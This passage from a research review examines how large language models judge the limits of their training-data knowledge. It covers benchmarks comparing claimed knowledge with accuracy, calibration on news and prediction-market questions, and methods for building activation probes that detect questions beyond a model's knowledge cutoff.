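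The results for different kinds of facts fit this explanation. On share prices, GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know the answer only 5% of the time. On the Fed's decisions, where a rough memory of the outcome is as good as an exact one, the gap between accuracy and claims was small for all four models. A fairer test of hidden knowledge would ask for the price without giving answer options and count how often the model gets it exactly right.

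The models' claims about what they knew still partly predicted their accuracy. GPT-5 was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and 61% of those it said it did not know. Part of this 34-point gap arose because GPT-5 denied knowing nearly all facts dated after its cutoff. The researchers therefore compared facts from the same period, which left a gap of 18 points for GPT-5, 39 for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama and 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. A model's claims can thus partly reflect which facts it knows within a period, as well as when its knowledge ends.

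Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, were much worse at judging which facts they would get right. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts but got 36% and 37% right. Their accuracy was close to chance for the whole period since 1999, yet they kept claiming knowledge until 2024. Testing them only on facts from 2025 would not have shown whether they were overconfident about everything.

### Why Llama's knowledge seems to end in 2021

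Llama 3.3 70B claimed knowledge for seven quarters past the measured end of its knowledge, but these claims stopped three quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. Most of its overconfidence therefore concerns precise figures from a period its training text covered, not events after the text ended. A model trained on a lot of text about the economy of 2022 may treat an inflation figure from that year as familiar without having learned it.

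Other tests give later dates. In *HindsightBench*, which asked about market movements, the related Llama 3.1 70B had an effective cutoff of December 2023. GPT-4o's knowledge of finance ends in early 2023 on FinDendro, but its scores on the news questions in *LLMLagBench* drop in October 2023. The type of fact probably explains much of the difference. Thousands of articles may report a major election, and people keep mentioning it for years, but few people later mention the average mortgage rate for a given month. A model needs many mentions to learn a fact reliably, so its knowledge of figures can drop off at a much earlier date than its knowledge of events.

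The two financial tests also use different rules. *HindsightBench* dates the cutoff by a model's claims to recall outcomes, and FinDendro dates the end of knowledge by accuracy. For Llama, a rule based on claims will give a later date than one based on accuracy.

FinDendro's sampling may push Llama's date even earlier. Before 2021, the sample has two economic figures, one share price and one Fed decision for each month. From 2021 onward, it has all twelve economic series, four share prices and one Fed decision. Fed decisions therefore make up about 40% of the facts counted after the controls before 2021, but only about 10% from 2021 onward. If a model answers accurately about Fed decisions but poorly about most other figures, its score will drop in 2021 even if it learned as much about 2021 as about 2020.

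Llama seems to be such a model. It got 32% of the economic figures right, compared with 43% of all the counted facts. If it knew 75% of the Fed's decisions and 32% of everything else throughout, its score would be about 49% before 2021 and 36% afterwards. The threshold would be 38%, so the rule would report that its knowledge ended in 2021 even though its knowledge hadn't changed. This is a rough illustration, because Llama presumably knew older figures better than recent ones. Estimating a separate boundary for each kind of fact, or using the same mix of facts in every month, would show how much of the effect is real. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 know many more of the figures, so the change in mix matters less for them.

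When the researchers lowered the thresholds from one half to one third, Llama's gap between knowledge and claims stayed at six to seven quarters, and the boundaries for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by at most one quarter. GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, so FinDendro does not establish how far GPT-4o's claims extend past its knowledge.

### Changing the wording

FinDendro also has models predict each value instead of recalling it, with the paired statements changed to "I already know the outcome" and "I do not know the outcome". Three of the four models claimed knowledge more often when predicting than when recalling, although a request for a prediction might be expected to reduce such claims. Llama's rate rose from 48% to 63%, while GPT-5's hardly changed, at 39%.

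Another prompt tells the model to assume it is the last day of the previous month and to answer as it would have then. GPT-5's claims of knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. Llama's claims fell from 63% to zero, with no change in accuracy. Both models' claims followed the instruction, but their answers still used what they had learned since that date. DeepSeek-V3.2's claims of knowledge rose from 37% to 46% when it was given the date.

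A knowledge claim is therefore a coarse measure of confidence under a particular wording. "I know this value" might correspond to 60% confidence in one model and 99% in another, so a researcher cannot compute a calibration error from it without also asking for a probability.

### Models from 2026

In *FinCutBench*, Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on newer models. They gave four OpenAI models and one DeepSeek model the same 1,800 questions about January to September 2026, three times each. In one version, the models had to choose among four answers, and in the other they could also choose "I don't know". The share of wrong answers in this table is calculated from the other published figures.

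| Model | Right when forced to choose | "I don't know" | Right when free to abstain | Wrong when free to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41.7% | 87.4% | 9.5% | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.5% | 84.6% | 10.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 35.6% | 82.9% | 9.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 38.0% | 63.7% | 18.9% | 17.4% |

GPT-6-Astra abstained on more than 96% of the questions when it was allowed to, and 98.4% of the answers it gave were right. Its forced-choice score is what it would get by answering 38% of the questions correctly and guessing on the rest. Some of that 38% may come from good inference from earlier data rather than memory, in which case abstaining was reasonable. Still, the model abstained on many questions it could have answered correctly.

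GPT-5.6-Terra abstained much less often and was wrong on nearly half of the questions it answered. It scored similarly to GPT-5.6-Sol when both were forced to choose, but gave more than five times as many wrong answers when allowed to abstain. The two models share a developer and version number, so neither a model's developer nor its generation is enough to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar dates.

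Some of these nine months may fall before the cutoff of a newer model, which may have trained on text from early 2026. The averages therefore show how willing each model was to answer questions about recent months, but not whether it abstained more often once the questions passed its cutoff. Splitting the same answers by month would show that.

### Judging whether news is true

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) tested three models on a question many users ask, whether something really happened. They collected 2,801 descriptions of real news from after the models' cutoffs and made a negated version of each. For comparison, they did the same with 2,700 articles from 2016 to 2020. The models had to answer "True" or "False" and could not abstain.

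*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) reports in its published version that the models hallucinated on 60.33% of post-cutoff questions; another version gives 57.33%. The 60.33% figure is the average share of real post-cutoff news that the three models called false (25%, 65% and 91%). The same average for pre-cutoff news is 54.7%, so the rate was less than six points higher after the cutoff.

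The full results show why the figure is so high for old news:

| Model | Period | Real news called true | Negated news called true | Both judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | pre-cutoff | 74% | 54% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | post-cutoff | 75% | 58% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | pre-cutoff | 48% | 42% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | post-cutoff | 35% | 28% | 15% |
| Phi-3 mini | pre-cutoff | 14% | 3% | 12% |
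| Phi-3 mini | post-cutoff | 9% | 2% | 8% |

Flipping a coin for each statement would get both statements in a pair right 25% of the time. Only Llama 3 8B beat that, by one percentage point, and only on news from before its cutoff. The models showed hardly any ability on this test even before the cutoff, so the small drop after it is weak evidence either way.

It is also doubtful that these answers express beliefs about the events. Judging by the percentages, Llama 3 8B gave the same answer to a statement and its negation in 68% of pre-cutoff pairs and 75% of post-cutoff pairs, although exactly one statement in each pair must be true. Phi-3 mini did so in 87% and 91%, nearly always answering "False". A model that calls most statements false will deny many real events even if it has no beliefs about them. Testing each event in both forms was a good decision, because testing only the real news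 would have hidden this pattern.

The two sets of news articles also differ in source and topic. The older articles came from 27 American publications, while the newer ones came from nine outlets and were all about politics. A peer reviewer asked how Alessa and colleagues had separated surprising events from predictable ones, such as a president serving out a term. They acknowledged that they had not and added this to the paper's limitations.

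Three changes to the prompt had mixed results. One told the model to answer "True" only if it was completely certain and "False" if it had any doubt. With this prompt, Llama 3 8B called 36% of real post-cutoff news true, down from 75%, and 16% of the negated news, down from 58%. The share of pairs it got right rose by one percentage point. The instruction made the model answer "False" more often, whether or not the statement was true. It also treats a lack of information about an event as evidence against it, which is the error behind many denials.

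Another prompt gave the model its cutoff date and asked it to make a good prediction about anything later. All three models then got fewer post-cutoff pairs right, at 18%, 10% and 2%. They also called fewer of the real pre-cutoff articles true, with Llama 3.2 3B falling from 48% to 25%. Naming the cutoff made the models more doubtful about news from before it as well as after.

The last prompt asked the models to label each answer as high or low confidence. It raised the share of correct post-cutoff pairs from 15% to 23% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 8% to 29% for Phi-3 mini, but lowered it from 21% to 19% for Llama 3 8B. The gains were about as large on pre-cutoff news, so the prompt seems to help with the task in general, not with post-cutoff news in particular.

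Llama 3 8B labeled its confidence "high" for 99.0% of its answers about real news from before the cutoff and 98.3% after it, although it was right on only 58% of all post-cutoff statements. Phi-3 mini's use of "high" on real news rose from 93.8% before the cutoff to 98.1% after it. For these two models, stated confidence was almost useless as a sign of missing knowledge. Llama 3.2 3B was less confident about real news after the cutoff (67%, down from 76%) but much more confident about negated news.

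All three models came out in 2024 and are small, with three to eight billion parameters. Neither their results nor the 57% figure shows how current models behave. The paired design would be worth repeating on newer models with "I don't know" as a third answer.

### Stating a probability in advance

Prediction markets offer questions whose answers were unknown when a model's training ended. People on these markets bet on events such as elections, company announcements and matches, and the rules state in advance how each question will be settled. Nel (2025, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*) built a test called KalshiBench from one such market, Kalshi. The test gave five models 300 yes-or-no questions that closed in October and November 2025, after all of their training cutoffs. Each model answered yes or no and then stated, from 0 to 100, how likely "yes" was. The prompt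 included an instruction to be calibrated.

The expected calibration errors ranged from 0.12 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.40 for GPT-5.2. Nel concludes that all five models were overconfident and that GPT-5.2's long reasoning made its calibration worse. The published counts suggest another explanation for much of that range. The models were supposed to state the probability that the answer was "yes", so a model that is 90% sure of "no" should state 10. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have reported how sure it was of its own answer instead.

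| Model | Published calibration error | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Average confidence in its own answer | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 191 | 177 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 204 | 42 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points |
| Kimi K2 | 0.298 | 211 | 70 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 231 | 1 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points |
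| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 228 | 117 | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points |

GPT-5.2's answers with a number above 90 support this reading. The event happened in only 34% of those cases, and Nel treats that figure as the model's accuracy. But the same paper reports that about 28% of the model's answers at that level of confidence were wrong, so about 72% were right. Both figures can be correct if the model gave many of the high numbers alongside a correct "no". The other models, except Claude, seem to have made the same mistake on many questions.

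The table's last column avoids the problem because the paper's averages measure confidence in whichever outcome the model rated more likely, so 10 and 90 both count as 90% sure. On that measure, the models were overconfident by 4.5 to 16 points. They differ much less than the published errors suggest, and GPT-5.2 no longer comes last. With 300 questions, the margin of error on accuracy is about five points, so Claude's 4.5 points could be due to chance. The other four were probably overconfident to some extent. On answers given with at least 90% confidence, the five models' error rates ranged from 15% to 32%.

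In an older test, *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) collected 2,256 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, each with at least 100 forecasts. It tested 13 models, from GPT-2 to the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2, with training cutoffs between 2017 and 2023. It measured confidence from token probabilities because most of the models could not reliably state a percentage.

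Their calibration score differs from the usual one. It compares the model's confidence with a target based on $P$, the probability that the crowd had finally given to the outcome that occurred:

$$C^{\text{target}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad x=\log_2\frac{P}{0.5}.$$

If the crowd was evenly split, the target is 0.5. If the crowd was completely certain and right, $x$ is 1 and the target is only 0.73. The score therefore penalizes a model for being 95% sure of an outcome that the crowd correctly considered certain. The target also depends on the outcome, so nobody could have known it in advance. If the crowd gave an event 90% and it failed to occur, the target falls to 0.09. The published scores, from 0.32 to 0.82 on yes-or-no questions, therefore cannot show whether models were right 70% of the time when they were 70% confident.

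Yuan and colleagues tried five ways of combining ten answers from one Llama model into a single answer and a confidence. Accuracy stayed between 56% and 58%, but the calibration score ranged from 0.29 to 0.62. How a study measures confidence can matter more than which model it tests, so it needs to use the same method for questions about events before and after the cutoff.

The researchers also tested whether performance declined with distance from the cutoff, for example whether a model whose data ended in December 2017 predicted 2018 better than 2020. They found no clear decline, and take this as evidence that forecasting is a different skill from recalling facts. But the models were old and weak, and some scored worse than a coin flip, so they may have had little relevant knowledge to go out of date.

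*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) also suggests that models with similar forecasting accuracy can differ in calibration. Four leading models predicted the tournament's 104 matches before they were played. Their predictions were similar, and none beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

### Why a bad forecast is a different error

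A model can be well calibrated about future events without knowing much about them. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which uses 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, separates calibration from the rest of the Brier score. If $n_k$ of the $N$ forecasts state the probability $p_k$, and the event happens in a share $o_k$ of those cases and a share $\bar o$ of all cases, then

$$\mathrm{BS}=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(p_k-o_k)^2-\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}(o_k-\bar o)^2+\bar o(1-\bar o).$$

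The first sum measures miscalibration. The second, which is subtracted from it, measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and the remaining term depends only on the questions. On KalshiBench, 40% of the answers were "yes", so answering 40% every time would make both sums zero and give a Brier score of 0.24. Of the five models, only Claude Opus 4.5 did better, with 0.227, though the confusion over the scale made the others look worse than they were.

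A forecasting question also reveals that the outcome is uncertain. If a model is asked "Will the bill pass by November?" and replies "80%" when it should say 65%, it has misjudged the odds but still recognized that it doesn't know the outcome. If someone later asks "When did the bill pass?" and the model invents a date, it has failed to recognize that it doesn't know. A model could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other. KalshiBench tests only forecasting, so it cannot show how often the five models would have reported an invented outcome as fact.

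Overconfidence can also be larger on open questions than on yes-or-no questions. A model that knows nothing can get half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing. On KalshiBench it can get 60% right by always answering "no", so even if it were completely certain, it would be overconfident by only 40 points. On an open question, such as who won a local election, its chance of guessing correctly may be close to zero, so it can be overconfident by nearly 100 points. A 15-point gap between confidence and accuracy on prediction market questions therefore doesn't imply a similarly small gap on questions about past events.

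The two errors also need different corrections. If a model's forecasts are always about 15 points too confident, a developer can lower them all by a fixed rule, as Nel recommends. This would not work for the model in the earlier example, which states 80% confidence throughout but gets 78% right before its cutoff and 15% after. A rule based only on stated confidence has to give the same output in both periods. Lowering 80% to 15% would make the model's confidence accurate after the cutoff but much too low before it. Correcting this model requires information about whether the question is beyond its training data.

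Researchers could compare a model's confidence in forecasts and reports by asking about the same post-cutoff event in two separate prompts. In one, they would describe the event as still to come and ask for the probability of each outcome. In the other, they would ask what happened and allow "I don't know" as an answer. If the model's confidence is moderate in the forecast but near 100% in the report, it can estimate the odds but presents a guess as fact when asked what happened.

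### What to report for each month

A sound test would report its results by month, counted from each model's effective cutoff for the kind of fact being tested. Counting from the stated cutoff instead would, for example, include Llama's weak knowledge of 2022 economic figures in the pre-cutoff average. The test should use one set of questions to locate the effective cutoff and another to measure confidence. If the same questions are used for both, chance dips in accuracy will influence where the cutoff is placed and make the drop after it look larger.

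For each month, the report needs four figures: accuracy, abstention, average confidence and confident errors. Suppose that a month has $N$ questions, of which the model gets $R$ right, gets $W$ wrong and declines $A$. Let $W_{80}$ be the number of wrong answers to which it gave at least 80% confidence. Then

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{R}{R+W},\qquad \text{abstention}=\frac{A}{N},\qquad \text{confident errors}=\frac{W_{80}}{N}.$$

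Average confidence and accuracy cover the same answers, so subtracting accuracy from average confidence gives the model's overconfidence. Confident errors are reported as a share of all questions, including those the model declined, to show how often a user would encounter one. The 80% threshold is arbitrary, but researchers should choose it before the test.

The invented results below, for 200 questions a month, show why a single figure is not enough. Both models have the same results six months before their cutoffs.

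| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, 6 months before | 150 | 40 | 10 | 79% | 85% | 6 points | 10% |
| Model A, 6 months after | 20 | 150 | 30 | 12% | 83% | 71 points | 60% |
| Model B, 6 months after | 10 | 20 | 170 | 33% | 60% | 27 points | 2.5% |

Model A gives a confident wrong answer to most of the later questions. Model B declines so many that a user sees a quarter as many confident errors as before the cutoff, even though its overconfidence has also risen, from 6 to 27 points. A calibration score alone would therefore suggest that Model B has become less safe to use. Accuracy would also mislead if the report counted declined questions as wrong, because Model B would then score 5% and Model A 10%.

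A model can abstain from questions it could answer correctly, as GPT-6-Astra did, so the test should repeat the questions in a version that forces a choice. It should also include difficult questions about facts from well before the cutoff. If a model is just as overconfident about obscure facts from 2015, the cutoff is not the cause. For facts that could have changed since the cutoff, the report should give separate results for those that changed, those that didn't, and all of them together.

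Monthly results need many questions. With 200 questions in a month, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points, which is small enough to detect a steep fall. For recent years, FinDendro has only about ten facts a month that count toward knowledge, which gives a margin of about 31 points. It therefore reports boundaries by quarter and uses two quarters of data at a time to find them. *FinCutBench* has 200 questions for each month of 2026, so its existing answers could show, month by month, whether the newest models abstain more as their knowledge runs out.

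## Building a probe for the knowledge cutoff

If a model reports 80% confidence on questions from both before and after its cutoff, users can't tell from that number which side a question is on. The model's activations may still differ between the two. To find out, researchers collect questions from both sides, record the model's activations on each one, fit a linear probe to the activations from some of the questions, and test it on the rest. A careless choice at any step can produce a high test score that has little to do with the cutoff.

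### Choosing the questions

The two sets of questions should differ in when their answers became public and in as little else as possible. If the pre-cutoff set is mostly about elections and the post-cutoff set is mostly about football, a probe can score well by detecting the topic. Researchers therefore match the sets by topic, length, phrasing and type of answer. Recurring events such as the World Cup or the Oscars provide pairs of questions on the same topic, but each question usually needs a year to identify the event, and the year reveals the date. One-off events such as mergers and resignations are easier to use because the people or companies involved identify the event.

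The researchers also need to know which pre-cutoff answers the model has learned. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), a test of how well 36 models recognize names, found that appearing in the training text is "necessary but far from sufficient" for recognition. A set of obscure pre-cutoff facts could therefore be almost as unfamiliar to the model as the post-cutoff set.

If the pre-cutoff set includes only questions that the model answers correctly, the two sets differ in both date and knowledge, so a probe that detects missing knowledge of any age would look like a cutoff detector. The test therefore needs a third group of pre-cutoff questions that the model gets wrong, like the obscure ones in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*. A probe that scores this group like the other pre-cutoff questions is tracking dates, while one that scores it like the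 post-cutoff questions is tracking missing knowledge in general. Either could be useful, but only the first would be a cutoff direction, which is a line in activation space that separates pre-cutoff from post-cutoff questions.

### Recording the activations

The researchers run the model once over each prompt, without generating an answer, and save the residual stream at the last token, the only position that can hold information from the whole prompt. In a chat model, that token is usually part of the marker that opens the model's turn in the chat template, not part of the question.

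*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* records 29 vectors per question from Qwen3-1.7B, one from before the first of the model's 28 layers and one from after each layer. Each vector has 2,048 numbers, which makes 59,392 numbers per question. The vector from before the first layer is useful for checking the recording. It represents only the last token, which is the same for every question, so a probe trained on it should do no better than chance.

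It also matters that the activations are taken before the model starts its answer. Once the model has written "I don't", a probe could succeed by detecting the start of a refusal. A probe on the prompt alone could also be more useful in practice, because a system could run a web search before the model had written anything.

### Two ways to fit a direction

The simplest method takes the difference of class means. At one layer, let $x_i$ be the vector for question $i$, and let $\mu_{\text{pre}}$ and $\mu_{\text{post}}$ be the averages of the vectors for the pre-cutoff and post-cutoff questions. The direction $d$ runs from one average to the other, and the score of a new question $x$ shows which side of the midpoint it falls on:

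$$d=\mu_{\text{post}}-\mu_{\text{pre}},\qquad s(x)=d\cdot\Bigl(x-\frac{\mu_{\text{pre}}+\mu_{\text{post}}}{2}\Bigr).$$

A positive score means that the question looks post-cutoff.

Logistic regression instead searches for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that best predict the labels. Its output is a probability that the question is post-cutoff:

$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

With $y_i=1$ for post-cutoff questions and 0 for the others, training minimizes

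$$-\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln\hat y_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-\hat y_i)\bigr]+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

The sum penalizes confident mistakes. The last term discourages large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

A hypothetical example with two-dimensional activations and four questions shows how the methods differ. The first value is higher for questions about sport, and the second happens to differ between the two periods.

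| Question | Period | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | pre-cutoff | 1 | 1 |
| B | pre-cutoff | 4 | 1 |
| C | post-cutoff | 3 | 3 |
| D | post-cutoff | 6 | 3 |

The pre-cutoff mean is (2.5, 1) and the post-cutoff mean is (4.5, 3), so the difference is $d=(2,2)$ and the midpoint is (3.5, 2). This direction puts all four questions on the correct side. For a new question at (6, 1), the score is

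$$s=2\times(6-3.5)+2\times(1-2)=3,$$

so the method classifies it as post-cutoff.

Logistic regression with $\lambda=0.01$ arrives at roughly $w=(0.46,\,4.28)$ and $b=-10.18$. For the same new question,

$$w\cdot x+b=0.46\times6+4.28\times1-10.18=-3.14,$$

which gives a 4% probability of being post-cutoff. The two methods agree on all four training questions and disagree on the fifth.

The new question has the same second value as both pre-cutoff questions, but it is strongly about sport. The post-cutoff questions happened to involve more sport, so under the difference of means, sport counts as evidence of a later date. Logistic regression gives little weight to the first value, which measures sport, because the second value alone separates the periods. Matching the topics across the two periods would have removed the disagreement. Increasing the penalty $\lambda$ also turns the logistic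 direction toward the difference of means if the two classes are the same size.

The two methods can differ as much in real models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* fitted both to the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B to separate upcoming refusals from upcoming wrong answers, and the two directions were 63° apart. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) looked for a direction marking facts that changed after the cutoff. Its difference of means overlapped with the directions for wrong answers and for uncertainty, in one model with a cosine of 0.60 (an angle of 53°), while its trained probes' directions were nearly perpendicular to both. Models answer most questions about changed facts wrongly, so the difference of means between changed and unchanged facts also includes whatever accompanies wrong answers.

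### Testing on new topics and months

A probe's accuracy on its training questions means very little. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of how models respond to conflicts between values, trained probes with 8,192 inputs on 100 examples. With so many more inputs than examples, a linear probe can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random.

The study used three safeguards that would suit a cutoff probe equally well. It divided the examples into five parts and measured accuracy on each part with a probe trained on the other four. It penalized large weights, choosing the strength of the penalty within the training parts only. It also shuffled the labels 200 times per layer and repeated the whole procedure each time, to find out how well the method does when there is nothing to find. If $k$ of the 200 shuffled runs match or beat the real accuracy, the p-value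 is

$$p=\frac{k+1}{201},$$

so the smallest possible value is about 0.005.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* guards against overfitting in another way, by reducing each vector to its positions along the 16 directions in which the training vectors vary most before training the probe. The paper also warns that training 29 probes and reporting the best one will give a slightly inflated result even if no layer contains a signal, so researchers should choose the layer using only the training questions.

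Randomly splitting questions into training and test sets isn't strict enough for dated events. A question about who won an election and one about who lost it should go in the same set. Elbadry and colleagues kept all their questions about the same fact together for this reason. A harder test leaves out a whole topic, for example by training on politics and business and testing on sport.

To test whether the probe has found the cutoff, researchers could train it on questions from well before and well after the cutoff, then plot its average score for each of the months left out in between. If it has, scores should stay low until around the effective cutoff, then rise and stay high. If scores climb steadily from 2015 onward, the probe is tracking how recent the event is, and the training labels have only set a threshold on that scale. Repeating the test on a second model with a later cutoff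 would help distinguish these cases, because a rise at the cutoff should come later in that model.

### BBC headlines from 2020 and 2024

*LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. The researchers took BBC headlines from 2020 as news that Llama 2 7B had probably seen, and headlines from 2024, after the model's release, as news it could not have seen. They matched the two groups for length and, using a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences as vectors, for overall content. Each prompt contained the instruction "Tell more details about the news" and a headline. A classifier given Llama 2's activations at the last token of the request identified the correct group about 80% of the time.

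The classifier was a small neural network, not a linear probe. It computes

$$H=\text{down}\bigl(\text{up}(x)\times\text{SiLU}(\text{gate}(x))\bigr),$$

where "up", "gate" and "down" are sets of weighted sums and SiLU is a smooth curve. The multiplication lets the network separate groups that no straight line can. If the pre-cutoff questions were at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the post-cutoff questions at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), multiplying the two coordinates would separate them perfectly, while any straight line would put at least one on the wrong side. The 80% therefore does not establish that a cutoff direction exists. Logistic regression on the same activations would have been the obvious follow-up.

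The result also gives little information about where the boundary is. Llama 2's stated cutoff is September 2022, and the test had no headlines from 2021, 2022 or 2023. A classifier that changed its answer anywhere in those three years would have scored the same. Ji and colleagues did not check whether the model knew the 2020 stories. Even after matching, some of the accuracy could come from subjects that were in the news in only one of the two years.

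Price, Panickssery and colleagues reported in the same year that probes on activations could tell past events from future ones with 90% accuracy.

### The order in which a model learned things

In ordinary training, nobody outside the developer knows exactly when a model processed a given document. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) avoided this problem in *Fresh in Memory* (ICLR 2026) by teaching a model new facts in a controlled order. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with invented ones, such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not draw on what it already knew. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, using questions and answers about facts such as when each person was born and what they did.

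They then asked the model about the invented names using questions worded differently from those in fine-tuning, such as "What does sjdhf mean?", and recorded the activations before it answered. They averaged the activations for each group and computed an axis from the difference between the first and sixth averages. Along this axis, the six averages lined up in the order of training. The axis was built to separate the first group from the last, so the informative result is the order of the middle four. An axis computed from only the fifth and sixth groups also put the first four in the right order.

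The effect was similar in four fine-tuning runs with different invented names, and the lines were roughly parallel. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspect that the direction already existed in the model before fine-tuning.

Averages can line up even when the individual names overlap too much to classify. The researchers therefore trained logistic-regression probes on 80% of the names from two groups and tested them on the other 20%. At the last token of the prompt, in layer 13 of 16, the accuracies were:

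| Groups compared | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 6 | 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52% | 59% | 71% | 84% | 91% | 62% |

The probes could barely tell the two oldest groups apart but did somewhat better on the two newest. The signal is therefore strongest for recently learned material and fades with further training.

Several checks make it unlikely that the probes were detecting something trivial. Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the labels, when they used a model without fine-tuning, and when they mixed all the groups together from the start. They found similar results in three small Qwen2.5 models and in Llama 3.1 8B, where they used a less resource-intensive form of fine-tuning and accuracy was about 85%.

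The probes might also work because newer material produces larger activations or more confident outputs. To test this, the researchers trained a model on an early and a late group of names and measured 13 statistics for each name. Six described the activations, such as their overall size, and seven described the scores that the model gave to possible next tokens. For each set of statistics, they sorted the names into bins and discarded names until every combination of bins contained equally many early and late ones. They then compared probes trained on the remaining names with probes trained on random samples of the same size. Balancing reduced accuracy more than random removal did at only two of the last ten token positions. When they balanced measures taken from longer sampled continuations, accuracy dropped by several points at most of the positions, so confidence may account for a small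 part of the effect.

The axis exists, but it is less clear what it measures. Training on an old group again moved that group to the recent end, so the axis doesn't record when a name first appeared in training. Training on a group for 15 passes instead of five moved it further toward the recent end, so the amount of training matters as well as the timing. But after the researchers trained the model for another 30 passes on all six groups mixed together, a probe still distinguished the first group from the sixth 63% of the time, even though the model had by then been trained on both equally recently.

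A cutoff probe has to separate learned facts from facts that were never in the training text, but the model had trained on every name in the table. The researchers also examined names from groups the model had not yet reached. These fell at the old end of the axis, and after the fourth stage they were in the same place as names from the first group. A threshold on this axis would therefore confuse names the model learned early with names it had never seen. A second axis, fitted to separate seen names from unseen ones, kept them apart and also arranged the seen groups in order. Familiarity and recency may therefore share a mechanism, but a cutoff detector would need the second axis.

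Developers generally shuffle pretraining text, so a model may process an article about 2023 before one about 2015. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues shuffled their groups together from the start, the probes detected no trace of training order. A model could have such a trace for real dates if its developer added newer text in a later stage, as the developers of OLMo2 did. The experiment used fine-tuning on artificial facts and did not test this.

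### Facts that changed after the cutoff

Elbadry and colleagues used real dates and six chat models with two to nine billion parameters. They built 3,511 questions from the public database Wikidata about who led a government, coached a team, chaired an organization or owned a company in a given year. A fact counted as changed if the answer in April 2026 differed from the answer at the model's cutoff. They assumed cutoffs ranging from September 2022 to June 2024.

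The probe's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.98 when the questions covered all years. However, questions about changed facts mostly named late years, so the year alone was a strong clue to whether a fact had changed. When the researchers retrained and retested the probe using only questions about years after each model's cutoff, its AUROC fell to between 0.80 and 0.93.

Because this restriction leaves only questions about post-cutoff years, the probe is separating facts that later changed from facts that did not. The model can't have read about those changes, but it could have learned that some positions change hands often or that a particular coach was expected to leave. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.71 on the same questions for a simple formula based on how often each fact had changed before the cutoff. The frequency of past changes explains part of the result, but apparently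 not all of it.

The probe also worked on kinds of facts it had not been trained on. In a larger set with 18 kinds, the average AUROC was 0.88 when the probe had trained on other facts of the same kind, and 0.82 when the researchers left that kind out of training. The probe did not need an exact cutoff date, which helps because stated and effective cutoffs can differ considerably. When the researchers allowed for a cutoff up to a year earlier or later than stated, and trained only on facts whose label was the same throughout that range, the average AUROC was 0.84.

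To check that the signal depends on the model and not just on the question, the researchers compared pairs of models with different cutoffs. They gave both models identical prompts about facts that had changed between the two cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. But each model had its own probe, trained on that model's labels. If one of these facts was in the training data, one probe was trained to output "changed" and the other "unchanged". One pair was compared on 985 questions, which is more than the test set (a fifth of the data) contained, so many of these facts were in the training data unless the scores came from cross-validation. A classifier using only the words of the question could produce the same pattern if it were trained separately on each model's labels.

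These probes also used activations from the first meaningful token of the answer, slightly later than the end of the prompt, which the procedure above uses. By then the model has begun to write a name. The probe was not just detecting old names, since it gave higher scores when the model named a former officeholder for a changed fact than when it did so for an unchanged one. But this does not show whether activations from the end of the prompt would work as well.

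### Unknown facts and unseen names

A cutoff probe might not need to detect dates if models have a general signal for missing knowledge. Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, using questions written from Arabic Wikipedia articles. They asked each question eight times and counted a fact as known if at least 75% of the answers were right. For the probe, they compared known facts with facts the model got wrong all eight times, using 5,000 questions per model, half in Arabic and half in English.

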